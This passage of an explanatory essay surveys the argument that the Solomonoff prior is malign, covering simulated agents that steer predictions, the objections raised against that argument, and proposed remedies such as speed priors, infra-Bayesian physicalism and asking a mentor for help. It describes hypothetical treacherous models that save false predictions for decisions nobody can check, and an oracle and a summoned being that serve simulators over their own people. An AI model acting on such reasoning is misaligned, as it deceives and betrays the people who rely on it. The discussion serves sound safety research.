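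People in this debate call this saving the "anthropic update". *Some problems with making induction benign* stresses that the simulated agents can make this update but Solomonoff induction can't make it on its own. The prior doesn't take into account that somebody is using it, so it gives no more weight to data that a predictor might receive than to data from, say, a dust cloud.

A program might make the update without any agents, by directly describing the set of data streams that matter to people who use the prior. Michael Cohen, one of Christiano's critics, thinks this would take no more bits than describing a universe whose inhabitants make the update. Christiano expects it to take more, because the program would have to define the prior and specify what makes a decision important, while agents could work out both for themselves. Neither has settled this with a calculation, and the answer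 may depend on the choice of universal machine.

### How good are the estimates?

Xu's estimates of some of these quantities are guesses. They start from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. Programmers who compete to write very short code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that determines which cell to read and when, which brings the shortest version to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. A universe with agents might then take between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

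The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu notes that a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, and that one of twelve cells can copy itself in a related game. Neither is close to intelligent life, which might need a much larger pattern.

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine that suits a given group of agents. Ignoring the rest saves the agents 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the others saves them another 10 bits. The total of 30 to 40 bits is at most half of the 80 bits needed to describe even a 10-byte universe.

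Xu's case therefore depends on a third guess, that the observations of someone about to make an important decision with the prior contain at least a million bytes of information about that situation. If the agents saved even one ten-thousandth of this, they would save 800 bits, which would easily cover the 128 bits needed for a 16-byte universe but not the 8,000 needed for a 1,000-byte one. Xu admits some circularity here, because much of the million bytes also describes this particular decision, and the agents would have to specify those details too. The number of bits they would save is therefore the least certain figure in the argument, as well as the most important.

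Xu defends the argument by pointing out that it requires only one suitable universe. Even if most simulated agents are too complicated, too weak or uninterested, the right inhabitants of one simple universe could still control the prediction.

### How often could the agents lie?

The error limits from the opening section seem to rule out this kind of control. With the numbers above, the total probability that the predictor puts on wrong bits could never exceed $1{,}300\ln 2$, or about 901. A program that makes a confident false prediction also loses its weight as soon as the true data arrive, so the agents can't keep misleading the predictor forever.

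Agents inside a simulated world may be able to influence a decision even if their program is later refuted. If people act on a false prediction straight away, refuting the program a year later doesn't help them much. Christiano answers the objection that such programs get refuted by arguing that agents who can recognize important decisions will save their false predictions for those where nobody can check the answer in time. Giving the predictor more data beforehand doesn't help if the agents predict all of it correctly.

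The error limits also assume that the data come from a computable source. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so if people act on its predictions and the camera records what they do, the data may not be computable either. In that case there may be no finite $D$, and the limit of 901 need not apply.

### Can the agents control what the program reads?

The simplest way to get data out of a universe may be to start reading at the beginning of time, long before any agents exist. In our universe, the simplest place to read might be too far away for us to affect. If the program reads a Game of Life cell at every step, the agents may be unable to build a machine that changes the cell fast enough.

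Christiano answers that the direct hypothesis can't start at the beginning of time either, because the camera didn't exist then. The relevant comparison is between the agents' channel and the pointer to the camera. The program could wait for a huge but easily described number of steps, or start reading when it detects some rare signal. The agents could do their calculations slowly, store the results and broadcast them quickly later. They could also write to many channels at once.

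The attempt might take a lot of computing power, which the agents could use for things they care about more. But one calculation can serve many channels and targets, and some universes may have computing power to spare. If the agents had only a 1 percent chance of trying, this would add less than 7 bits to $S$.

#### Cohen's objection

Cohen argues that the agents cannot know which channel to use to steer the predictions. If the program is a Turing machine that simulates their universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the agents never see what the machine prints. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0.

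In Cohen's example, the machine has ten internal states and reads three tapes, each showing a 0 or a 1. This makes 80 situations, and in each one the machine might print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That allows $3^{80}$ possible output rules, and even agents who understood the rest of the machine perfectly could only guess among them. Specifying the right one would take about 127 bits. A special-looking place in their universe is no more likely to control the output than anywhere else.

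If the agents assume that somebody is still using their program, they can infer that its output has matched the data so far. Cohen thinks this would give them a good reason to carry on as normal, because any deliberate change might spoil the match, and their program would then lose its weight.

Christiano accepts that the agents can't know the output rule but thinks they should be compared with the camera. The direct hypothesis also needs an output rule, and a rule that reads one particular camera is complicated. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data might be a shifting arrangement of cells on a moving hard drive, and the program would need many extra instructions to find and decode it. Agents who understood their physics could make something much easier to read, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps, creating collisions of unprecedented energy or building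 a quadrillion cameras that all record the same message. Most of these efforts would have no effect on the output, but together they might affect it under many more of the possible rules than one ordinary camera would.

This seems right about description length, because uncertainty about the output rule makes both hypotheses longer. Cohen's argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that the agents would want to try. They would be spending resources on a channel that almost certainly doesn't work, and they would never find out whether it did. Cohen also objects to the 1 percent attempt, because an agent that gives 1 percent of its concern to a goal doesn't normally choose at random, one time in a hundred, to act as if it cared about nothing else.

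#### Rival agents

Different groups of agents will want different things, so their influences may cancel out, and if they expected this, they might not try. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe may outweigh all the others, and that few groups will care about the same decision. If a hundred equally powerful groups did want to control the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1 percent, or they could agree to pursue a compromise.

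If the simulated agents' influences cancelled perfectly, they would not steer the predictor toward either answer, but it would still be unreliable. Suppose the agents have 90 percent of the weight, split evenly between predicting a 0 and a 1, and the direct hypothesis has the other 10 percent and correctly predicts a 1. The predictor then gives the right answer a probability of only 55 percent, which is little better than a coin flip.

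### Can they simulate someone who uses the prior?

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the argument overlooks that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. A Turing machine can simulate only computable universes, and nobody in a computable universe can use the real prior, so agents who look for its users by simulating universes will never find any. They might find people using a computable approximation, but then they would need a reason to think that they could influence the approximation by influencing the real prior, or vice versa.

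A practical approximation would also have to favour programs that run quickly. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, because it has to simulate their whole history before it prints anything useful. The agents can therefore influence the Solomonoff prior itself, but the people they can simulate instead use approximations that ignore such slow programs.

If the approximation does run the agents' program, the agents face another problem. To simulate the approximation's user, they would have to simulate a computer that is simulating them. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so their simulation never catches up with the present. They would see the program's output being read only long after it had happened.

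One reply is that the agents don't need to simulate the user exactly. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess what will persuade it without simulating the government and the other nine experts. The agents could similarly reason about how people in a universe with the real prior would behave. But nostalgebraist doubts that a good approximation to the prior would lead to approximately the right conclusions about the prior. Engineers who ignored the friction of air because it is very small would get the drag on a wing badly wrong, and small errors in a system's model of itself might matter just as much.

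Steiner suggests a more specific way around the problem, for a universe that is computable except for one device, an oracle that gives the Solomonoff prior's predictions. The agents can simulate this universe up to the moment when someone first consults the oracle, because everything before then is computable. This shows them what data the person is about to enter. They write those data in their own universe, followed by the answer they want the oracle to give.

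After that first answer, the agents can simulate what would happen for each possible reply. Specifying the branch that actually occurred adds one bit to their program for every bit of the oracle's answer. But the direct hypothesis generally needs those extra bits too, because no program can compute the oracle's answers. If the agents already control the oracle, they know what its answers will be, so their program doesn't need the extra bits.

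Steiner's method works only if some universe contains such an oracle, and ours probably doesn't. That reduces the argument's practical importance more than its validity, since the original claim was about what would happen if someone did use the prior.

#### Steiner's view that the effect is small

Steiner began as a sceptic and became convinced by estimating the lengths of the two hypotheses. The direct hypothesis has to specify one computer among all the similar ones in our universe, while the agents only have to specify it among the computers that use the Solomonoff prior. How much easier that is depends on how many people use the prior.

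With the invented numbers from before, if only one person in our universe ever uses the prior, the agents need about 300 bits to pick out our universe and hardly any to find the camera. $S$ is then about 700, and their hypothesis outweighs the direct one by a factor of $2^{600}$. If every similar computer used the prior, the agents would still need the full 1,000 bits to find this camera, so $S$ would be 1,700 and the direct hypothesis would outweigh theirs by a factor of $2^{400}$. On this view, the first use of the prior is the most dangerous, especially if something important depends on it and the user has never heard of the problem.

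Steiner concludes that the prior is malign but that this is mostly a curiosity, because nobody has an oracle for it. Whether the danger carries over to approximations is a separate question. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) denies that the danger depends on the Solomonoff prior.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of universal agents, long thought Christiano's argument failed. Wyeth reasoned that if the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps that probability is right and we should take it seriously too, in which case the agents wouldn't be tricking anyone. Wyeth partly gives up this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

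Wyeth's example has two universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. Someone in Predictoria uses the Solomonoff prior to make decisions. A powerful civilization in Adversaria simulates Predictoria and may interfere with the simulation after important decisions. The decision-maker must therefore consider both what would happen in the real Predictoria and what the simulators might do.

Wei Dai, whose objections to Solomonoff induction came up earlier, gives a version in which both universes have the same laws of physics and differ only in their initial conditions. Adversaria builds a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria and hides tiny robots in them that can alter crucial events. The lengths of the two descriptions are

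$$K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to Predictoria})$$

$$K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to one replica})$$

where $P$ is the shared physics and $I_P$ and $I_A$ are the initial conditions. If the initial conditions are about equally simple and it takes about as many bits to point to one place as to another, each replica has about the same weight as the original. All the replicas together then have a trillion times as much. The program doesn't have to describe the robots or the civilization that built them, because these arise from the physics.

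Dai's comparison also depends on how often civilizations like Predictoria turn into ones like Adversaria. If only one in a billion did, the trillion replicas would still put the simulations ahead by about a thousand to one, but if only one in a quadrillion did, the original would be ahead by the same factor.

#### Why Wyeth changed sides

The Solomonoff prior treats the predictor as outside the world it predicts, so it doesn't favor hypotheses in which the predictor runs on a computer in that world. The data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The direct hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The Adversaria hypothesis already implies much of this information, because Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision makers. Every predictor of our universe that we know of is part of it, so Wyeth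 now regards treating the predictor as outside the world as a mistake in the prior, which simulators might be able to exploit.

Wyeth compares the reasoning to an argument for God that might appeal to someone who thinks the mind is separate from the physical world. The argument is that it is surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in creatures like itself. Most of us would not find this a strong argument, but a predictor that assigned a low probability to being inside a robot may give substantial weight to the corresponding argument about Adversaria.

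The choice between the two hypotheses then depends on whether it takes more bits to describe Adversaria's physics or to point to the predictor in Predictoria. Wyeth isn't sure which takes more. But pointing to the predictor can't take many more bits than describing Adversaria's physics, so any advantage Adversaria has is small. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so given its physics, the idea of intelligence should take few bits to describe, and that idea makes it easier to point to the predictor.

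#### What could still go wrong for Adversaria

Wyeth lists several remaining obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, and it has to evolve intelligent life without a description of intelligence in its program, because a shorter program could use that description to point to the predictor directly. Life probably also has to evolve fairly early, because late times may take too many bits to specify. The reply that huge numbers can have short descriptions overcomes this last obstacle only if the agents can act at one of the late times that are easy to specify.

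Adversaria's inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They need enough computing power to run the simulations, and they may have to coordinate with rivals in other universes whom they can't easily predict. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's predictor must also be able to reason about Adversaria, even though it can only approximate the Solomonoff prior.

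#### Interventions that never come

Wyeth also argues that the simulation hypothesis loses weight over time. A full description of a simulated Predictoria must specify when the simulators intervene. Fewer than $2^k$ moments can have descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so moments at which an intervention is reasonably likely become rarer as time passes. Each time one passes without an intervention, the predictor has a little more evidence that it isn't in that kind of simulation.

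Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation in which each pivotal moment has a 10 percent chance of an intervention. Each time a pivotal moment passes without one, the agent multiplies the odds by 0.9, so it takes 66 such moments for the odds to drop below 1 to 1. If pivotal moments come once a year, the agent will worry about simulators for most of a lifetime, especially around the decisions that matter most. Wyeth accepts that the fear could last for many years, so the argument limits the problem but does not remove it.

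Dai thinks the simulators could avoid even this gradual loss. After each intervention, they could shut down the altered simulation and use the computing power to start a new one from the current state of an untouched Predictoria. Many simulations would then always match everything the predictor has seen. Wyeth replies that the simulators must intervene at a later moment in each new simulation, and most later moments take more bits to describe.

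Wyeth's best guess is that the Solomonoff prior probably isn't malign in practice, because Adversaria has no overwhelming advantage at the start, faces many obstacles, and loses weight over time. That judgment is reasonable for simulators who intervene whatever the agent does, but it is less reassuring about simulators who intervene only to punish disobedience.

Suppose an agent can choose an action worth 1 or one worth 0.5, and the simulators want it to choose the second. In the simulation, the first action leads to a punishment worth 0, and the second is still worth 0.5. If the agent gives probability $w$ to being in the simulation, the first action has an expected value of $1-w$, so the agent obeys when $w$ is more than one half. If the punishment is worth −1,000 instead, a probability of 0.1 percent is enough. As long as the agent obeys, the simulation and the ordinary world predict the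 same observations, so the simulation's probability doesn't change, just as the hell world's doesn't under a dogmatic prior.

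## Does that danger go beyond the Solomonoff prior, and what could prevent it?

Matolcsi argues that simulators could steer any predictor that takes seriously the possibility of being in a simulation, whatever prior it uses. If they could steer only the Solomonoff prior, they would do no harm, because nobody can run it.

### The oracle that recommends surrender

In Matolcsi's example, people have built an oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what they will observe after each possible decision. A neighbouring alien civilization demands some of their territory. The people ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

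An ordinary forecast favours war, because the humans would almost certainly win and the demands are costly and unjust. But the oracle notices that it would take little compute to simulate just an oracle and its observations while it thinks about one momentous question. If some civilizations do this, there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. A natural reason to run such a simulation is to influence real oracles that reason in this way.

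The oracle then judges that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values, so the simulators would probably favour the aliens. They would show the oracle a president who is disappointed after a war and satisfied after a surrender. The oracle therefore reports that surrender is more likely to win the president's approval, and the people who trust it hand over their planets.

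Making a predictor honest and free of goals doesn't prevent this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, proposes training a predictor that has no stake in the outcomes it predicts, but Matolcsi's oracle has no stake in them either.

In Matolcsi's argument, the simulation gets its weight from the many copies of the oracle that the simulators run. Christiano's simulators might run only one copy, which gets its weight from being in a place that a short program can find. Comparing numbers of copies in an infinite universe requires some way of weighting them, and the Solomonoff prior supplies one.

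### Probabilities and stakes

Part of the problem is that the oracle and the people have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. Matolcsi imagines a farmer on a surrendered planet who asks why simulators interested only in an oracle would simulate a poor farmer in such detail. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but that the simulation contains only the one sentence it has just heard from him.

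Making the oracle assume that the people exist would not be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth still takes few resources for a civilization that can influence the future of another universe by doing it. Matolcsi therefore thinks the main problem is the question the people asked. They asked for a probability, but they care about probabilities weighted by how much depends on their decision, and much more depends on it in the real world than in a simulation that will soon end.

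Suppose there are 100 copies of the decision that look the same to the oracle, 99 of them simulated. In the real one, the president will approve with probability 90 percent after a war and 20 percent after a surrender. In the simulations, the president always approves of surrender and never of war. The oracle's probability of approval is then 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent, after a war and 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2, or 99.2 percent, after a surrender.

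Now suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 in each simulation and 1,000,000 in the real world, where it determines who controls a large region of space. War is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9,000. Surrender is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.99, or about 2,001. War is now better, even though the probability of being in a simulation is still 99 percent. This holds whenever a good outcome in the real world is worth more than about 141 times as much as one in a simulation.

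Matolcsi recommends that people also bet mostly as if they were in the real world. Matolcsi believes that anyone thinking about simulations is probably in a short one, run by someone curious about such thoughts, and might soon see a message of thanks in the sky. But Matolcsi would not bet $100 on seeing it, because the winnings would be worthless in a world that is about to end.

This account of what the people should want from the oracle is convincing, but it is harder to turn into a question. To weight its answer by the stakes, the oracle has to know what the people value and how much they value it. Asking about the president's approval was a way to avoid specifying those values.

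### Selfish agents and generous simulators

The calculation assumes that the agent cares about what happens in the real world even if it is probably not there. A selfish agent cares only about what happens to this copy of itself. If this copy can get a reward of at most 1 wherever it is, and approval earns that reward, surrender is worth 0.992 to it and war 0.009. The million-fold difference in stakes has disappeared. (A selfish agent can still ignore simulations that end before they pay anything.)

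Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish agents, and suspects that caring about "this me" but not the other copies is incoherent. A person could instead care about others in proportion to their similarity, which would include copies. That may be good advice for a person, but AIXI maximizes its own reward signal, and a designer could build an agent that approximates AIXI whether or not that goal is coherent.

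Simulators who can reward surrender are also a problem for unselfish agents. In the example, if the agent surrenders, the real world loses 70 percent of 1,000,000, or 700,000. The simulators can outweigh this loss by making surrender worth more than about 7,071 in each of the 99 simulations. A civilization in a vast universe might find that easy. Matolcsi replies that if the simulators' universe is so large, decisions made there matter even more than decisions made in its simulations. This reply helps only if the agent assigns enough probability to being an unsimulated decision maker in a universe of that size.

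The simulators may not have to deliver the rewards they promise. In a comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a reader imagines simulators who promise to run trillions of copies of an agent and reward every copy that obeys. Even an agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions will obey if it thinks it is probably one of those copies. Another commenter objects that a trillion copies don't have a trillion times the weight of one under the Solomonoff prior, and that a broken promise refutes the simulation hypothesis. But by the time the promise is broken, the agent may already have handed all its power to the simulators' representative.

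### Why the simulation looks simple

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, agrees that the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior but gives a different reason. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that a predictor is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations, and is intelligent enough to estimate which civilizations simple universes produce, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology.

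Kosoy illustrates this with a fable. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to repair a weakness in their cosmos. It quickly learns the laws of their world, but those laws don't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. A simulation would explain this, because simulators would want to simulate the one mind worth influencing. The being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them instead of the wizards.

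Answering the being's question lengthens a hypothesis by the length of its bridge rule, the part that says which events in the hypothesis's world are the agent's observations. In an interview, Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy points out that a physical theory describes things like quantum fields, not what a camera shows when it turns two degrees to the right. Translating one into the other takes long, ugly instructions. Simulators make most of these instructions unnecessary by writing the same data into something easy to describe, such as their universe's equivalent of electron spins.

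An agent whose hypotheses are about its own observations also makes stranger mistakes. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis "physics is normal until all the pixels go black, and then a constant of nature changes" is only slightly longer than the ordinary one, because "all the pixels are black" describes what the agent sees in very few words. The same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles, and no physicist would expect a towel to change the laws of nature. This example supports Kosoy's diagnosis well because it shows the same fault without any simulators.

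One commenter on Kosoy's review doubts that a sensible reasoner would be 95 percent sure of an argument from metacosmology, and suggests that an AI could stop and ask whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answers that an agent that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated slight conflicts, Kosoy argues, the simulation hypothesis would still outweigh the alternatives because its advantage is astronomical.

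### Looking for oneself in the world

Kosoy's remedy is to describe the world from the outside and have the agent locate itself within it. The remedy builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility over the set is highest. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least that worst-case value.

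An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose that in a stream of bits, the even-numbered ones are 1 with probability 60 percent and the odd-numbered ones are always 1. A Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. One is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin flips. The other treats the even bits as fair coin flips but gives each odd bit a 90 percent chance of being 1. The second gains on the first by a factor of about 1.8 for each pair of bits, so the agent becomes certain that the even bits are fair coin flips, only because the hypothesis that was right about them predicted the odd bits badly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give each even bit a 60 percent chance of being 1 and allow any values for the odd bits, so the odd bits don't count against it.

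Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021. In this theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if what happens in it depends on the program's output. The agent knows its own source code, so it can ask where the world runs that code and what inputs the code receives there. The agent should expect to see those inputs. This only works if the agent is uncertain about what its program will output, so the theory needs sets of distributions. With single distributions, the bridge transform gives the result that nearly every program is always running.

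The hypothesis no longer needs a bridge rule, which changes the bit counts. In the invented example from the previous section, the direct hypothesis took 300 bits for our physics and 1,000 for the pointer to the camera, and the simulation hypothesis was 100 bits shorter. Without the bits for the pointer, the output channel and the choice of this camera's data, each hypothesis needs only 300 bits for its physics, so neither has a large advantage. Kosoy claims only that the simulation hypothesis remains but loses its astronomical lead.

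Christiano accepts that this removes one of the simulators' advantages but doubts that it is enough. A rule such as "act only when nearly certain" stops working if the harmful hypotheses are more than about 30 bits ahead, a factor of about a billion in probability, and simulators still gain from concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy asks what the simulation hypotheses could still explain better once only the laws of physics are left to explain. If a constant of nature had exactly the value that simulators would prefer, that would be real evidence of a simulation, and the agent would be right to believe it.

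Christiano and Kosoy came closer to agreement on how the agent should choose actions. Christiano thinks it should choose them by their effects on what it values, not by predicting its own experiences. The simulation might dominate the agent's predictions without accounting for most of what the agent values, which is also Matolcsi's point about stakes. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism already does something like this, because it evaluates whole policies without separately forecasting what the agent will see.

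Much less has been proved about the theory than one would want. Kosoy told Filan that agents in the same universe should reach the same beliefs under it, which would rule out the disagreement between the oracle and the farmer, but this was only a conjecture. (Robert Aumann's agreement theorem assumes that the agents share a prior, and agents whose priors are about their own observations do not.) Performance guarantees for physicalist agents had not been worked out either. The theory permits only preferences under which running an extra computation never makes things worse. The destruction of the universe would then always be the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering could never be bad overall. Kosoy regards this restriction as the strongest objection.

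An agent might discover physicalism itself, as one of its hypotheses. AIXI couldn't, because the hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's source code, which is infinitely long. An agent with a finite program might, but Kosoy warns that the hypothesis could itself be an agent with its own goals, which might bring back the same danger.

### Penalizing slow programs

The simulators' program is short but slow, so a prior that penalizes running time should give it less weight. A speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the simulation hypothesis leads by 100 bits but takes $2^{150}$ times as long to run, it ends up 50 bits behind.

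However, the direct hypothesis also simulates a universe, so it too incurs a heavy penalty for computation. As a commenter on Wyeth's post notes, a strict time limit would usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses. The prior would then favor some faster program that need not resemble physics and might be an efficient reasoner with goals of its own.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports a further objection from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, that a program that is fast overall can contain slow parts. Suppose two programs each search for a neural network to classify ten images. The first searches for 1,000 steps and finds a network that takes 100 steps per image, for a total of 2,000 steps. The second searches for 5,000 steps and finds a network that takes 10 steps per image, for a total of 5,100. The speed prior favours the first program, whose network runs for ten times as long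 on each image. That network could use the extra time to work out how to influence whoever uses its answers.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, penalize memory instead of time. Their agent works in a sealed room, and its episode ends when the operator opens the door. They prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably settle on models of the world that give it no reason to seek power outside the room. They assume that any equally accurate model that does give it such a reason needs more memory than the true one. The same assumption would count against a program that simulates a distant civilization to predict one room. The assumption is plausible, since modelling a larger system usually takes more memory, but the result doesn't cover what the agent does in the short run.

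### Hiding the machine, or refusing to listen

Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine the choice of universal machine, to stop simulators from aiming at users whose machine suits them. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history exactly to know which machine to expect. This fails if some universes can simulate precise histories with little computation, or if simulators in different universes coordinate and share the influence. It also removes only the 20 to 30 bits that Xu guessed simulators save by knowing the machine, and they could still aim at places that are easy to describe on most machines.

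An agent could instead adopt a policy of never giving simulators what they want. If they run simulations only because the agent would comply, they have no reason to simulate an agent that wouldn't. Similarly, kidnappers have little reason to target someone known never to pay ransoms. One commenter on Wyeth's post defends refusing simulators as good decision theory.

Another commenter replies that an agent needs a model of its situation to choose a policy, and it gets that model from its prior. To the agent, a harmful hypothesis is just a belief about how the world works. Its model might suddenly predict that nearly every available action leads to disaster, with no sign that a simulator is responsible. The agent can't disregard its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to harm it, because that is a belief too. This reply seems decisive against a policy of ignoring every prediction of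 disaster, since an agent that followed it would also ignore ordinary dangers, such as walking off a cliff. A narrower policy might still help an agent that can tell a simulator's threat from an ordinary danger.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

A false prediction is dangerous only if the agent acts on it, so the agent could ask someone what to do whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers its most probable world-models, enough of them to reach a combined probability of, say, 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

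They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it, even if the agent's designers couldn't have described the event. Handing power to a stranger's AI might be such an event. However, if even one of the leading models contains a simulator's threat, the agent will assume that disobedience gets punished, because it is pessimistic, and may obey until the mentor shows it otherwise.

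Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the idea to an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time, so it never asks when the models agree. Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a treacherous model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The agent then does A with probability 0.1, does B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.6.

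If the true model has a prior weight of $w$ and the agent ignores models below a threshold $\alpha$, the true model always stays among the leaders with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. With $w=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.00001$, that is 99 percent. The limit on asking is

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, the right-hand side is about $5\times10^{19}$, which would allow the agent to ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait. In practice it can do far better. In a toy problem with about half a million possible demonstrators, Cohen and colleagues' agent asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps.

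In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about this result, Christiano objects that treacherous models could take turns. If each one predicts perfectly except at a single moment, different from the others', the agent has to ask a separate question to eliminate each one. Cohen replies that the models have no reason to help each other by spreading out. Many would choose the same important moments, and one question would then eliminate them all. Christiano answers that a competent model would avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question.

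Kosoy proposed a simpler rule for a deterministic demonstrator and yes-or-no predictions. If the harmful hypotheses together have a weight of at most $\varepsilon$, the agent can safely follow any majority that leads by more than $\varepsilon$. It also goes ahead without asking when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks. The true hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$, and the agent ignores anything lighter. The number of questions is then roughly

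$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

because each question at first eliminates about half the remaining weight, and later ones eliminate at least one hypothesis each. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.000001, the agent asks about 1,010 times.

Christiano accepted the calculation but thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. A treacherous model 100 bits shorter than the true one would be enough to make the ratio that large. Cohen expects the true model to be shorter, because a treacherous one has to compute both the truth and when to deviate from it. Christiano replies that the shortest way to compute something may be to run a program that finds a program, as in Xu's example of the programming language.

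Deferral therefore depends on how much more prior weight the harmful hypotheses start with, and shorter bridge rules are one reason they start with more. In the same discussion, Kosoy suggested a prior that chooses the physics by simplicity and then passes its output through a large, randomly wired machine. Every hypothesis can then have a long bridge rule with little penalty, so simulators gain little by needing only a short one. Christiano worries that simulators could exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior. But if these changes brought the ratio down to a thousand, asking for help would be practical.

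The agent also needs somebody who knows the answer. A demonstrator can always show an imitator what to do by doing it, but nobody can tell Matolcsi's oracle what the president will think in ten years.

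## Why do expected utilities stop converging when utility has no upper limit?

An expected utility is the sum of each hypothesis's probability multiplied by its utility. The probabilities sum to at most one, so the expected utility is finite if utility has an upper and a lower limit, however many hypotheses there are. If utility is unbounded, the terms need not shrink, and the sum may be infinite or have no definite value.

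### Two games that expected value cannot price

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the first such game in 1713. In its modern form, the St Petersburg gamble, somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n$ dollars, where $n$ is the number of flips. The expected payout is

$$\frac12\cdot 2+\frac14\cdot 4+\frac18\cdot 8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots=\infty$$

The player wins \$4 or less in three out of four games, yet a player who maximizes expected money should pay any finite sum to play once, because almost all of the expected value comes from prizes that are almost never won. If the bank could pay out at most $2^{30}$ dollars, about a billion, the game's expected value would be \$31, and each doubling of the bank's funds would add only \$1.

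Gabriel Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli replied that a rich person gains less from an extra dollar than a poor person does. If utility is the square root of the amount won, the game is worth the same as a sure \$5.83. But if the prizes are $4^n$ dollars, their square roots are $2^n$ and the expected utility is infinite again. Modern versions therefore state the prizes directly in units of utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains.

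Every prize in the St Petersburg game is finite, so an agent that values the game at infinity will want to trade whatever it wins for another turn. It also won't prefer the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more for every possible number of flips, because both games have infinite expected value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) adds that such an agent won't prefer a higher chance of the better of two options. For example, it will value a 90 percent chance of playing St Petersburg the same as a 1 percent chance, since both have infinite expected value.

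The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game because nobody has a bank large enough to offer it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answer that if there is even one chance in a trillion that the offer is genuine, its expected value is infinite. To avoid this, the agent would have to give the game a probability of exactly zero. A prior over all computable worlds can't assign it zero, because a short program can simulate the coin and the payments.

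Harris Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game (2004) is worse. It uses the same coin, but the player wins $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses $2^n/n$ when $n$ is even. If we add the terms in the order of the flips, we get

$$1-\frac12+\frac13-\frac14+\frac15-\cdots=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

We could also take two losses after each gain:

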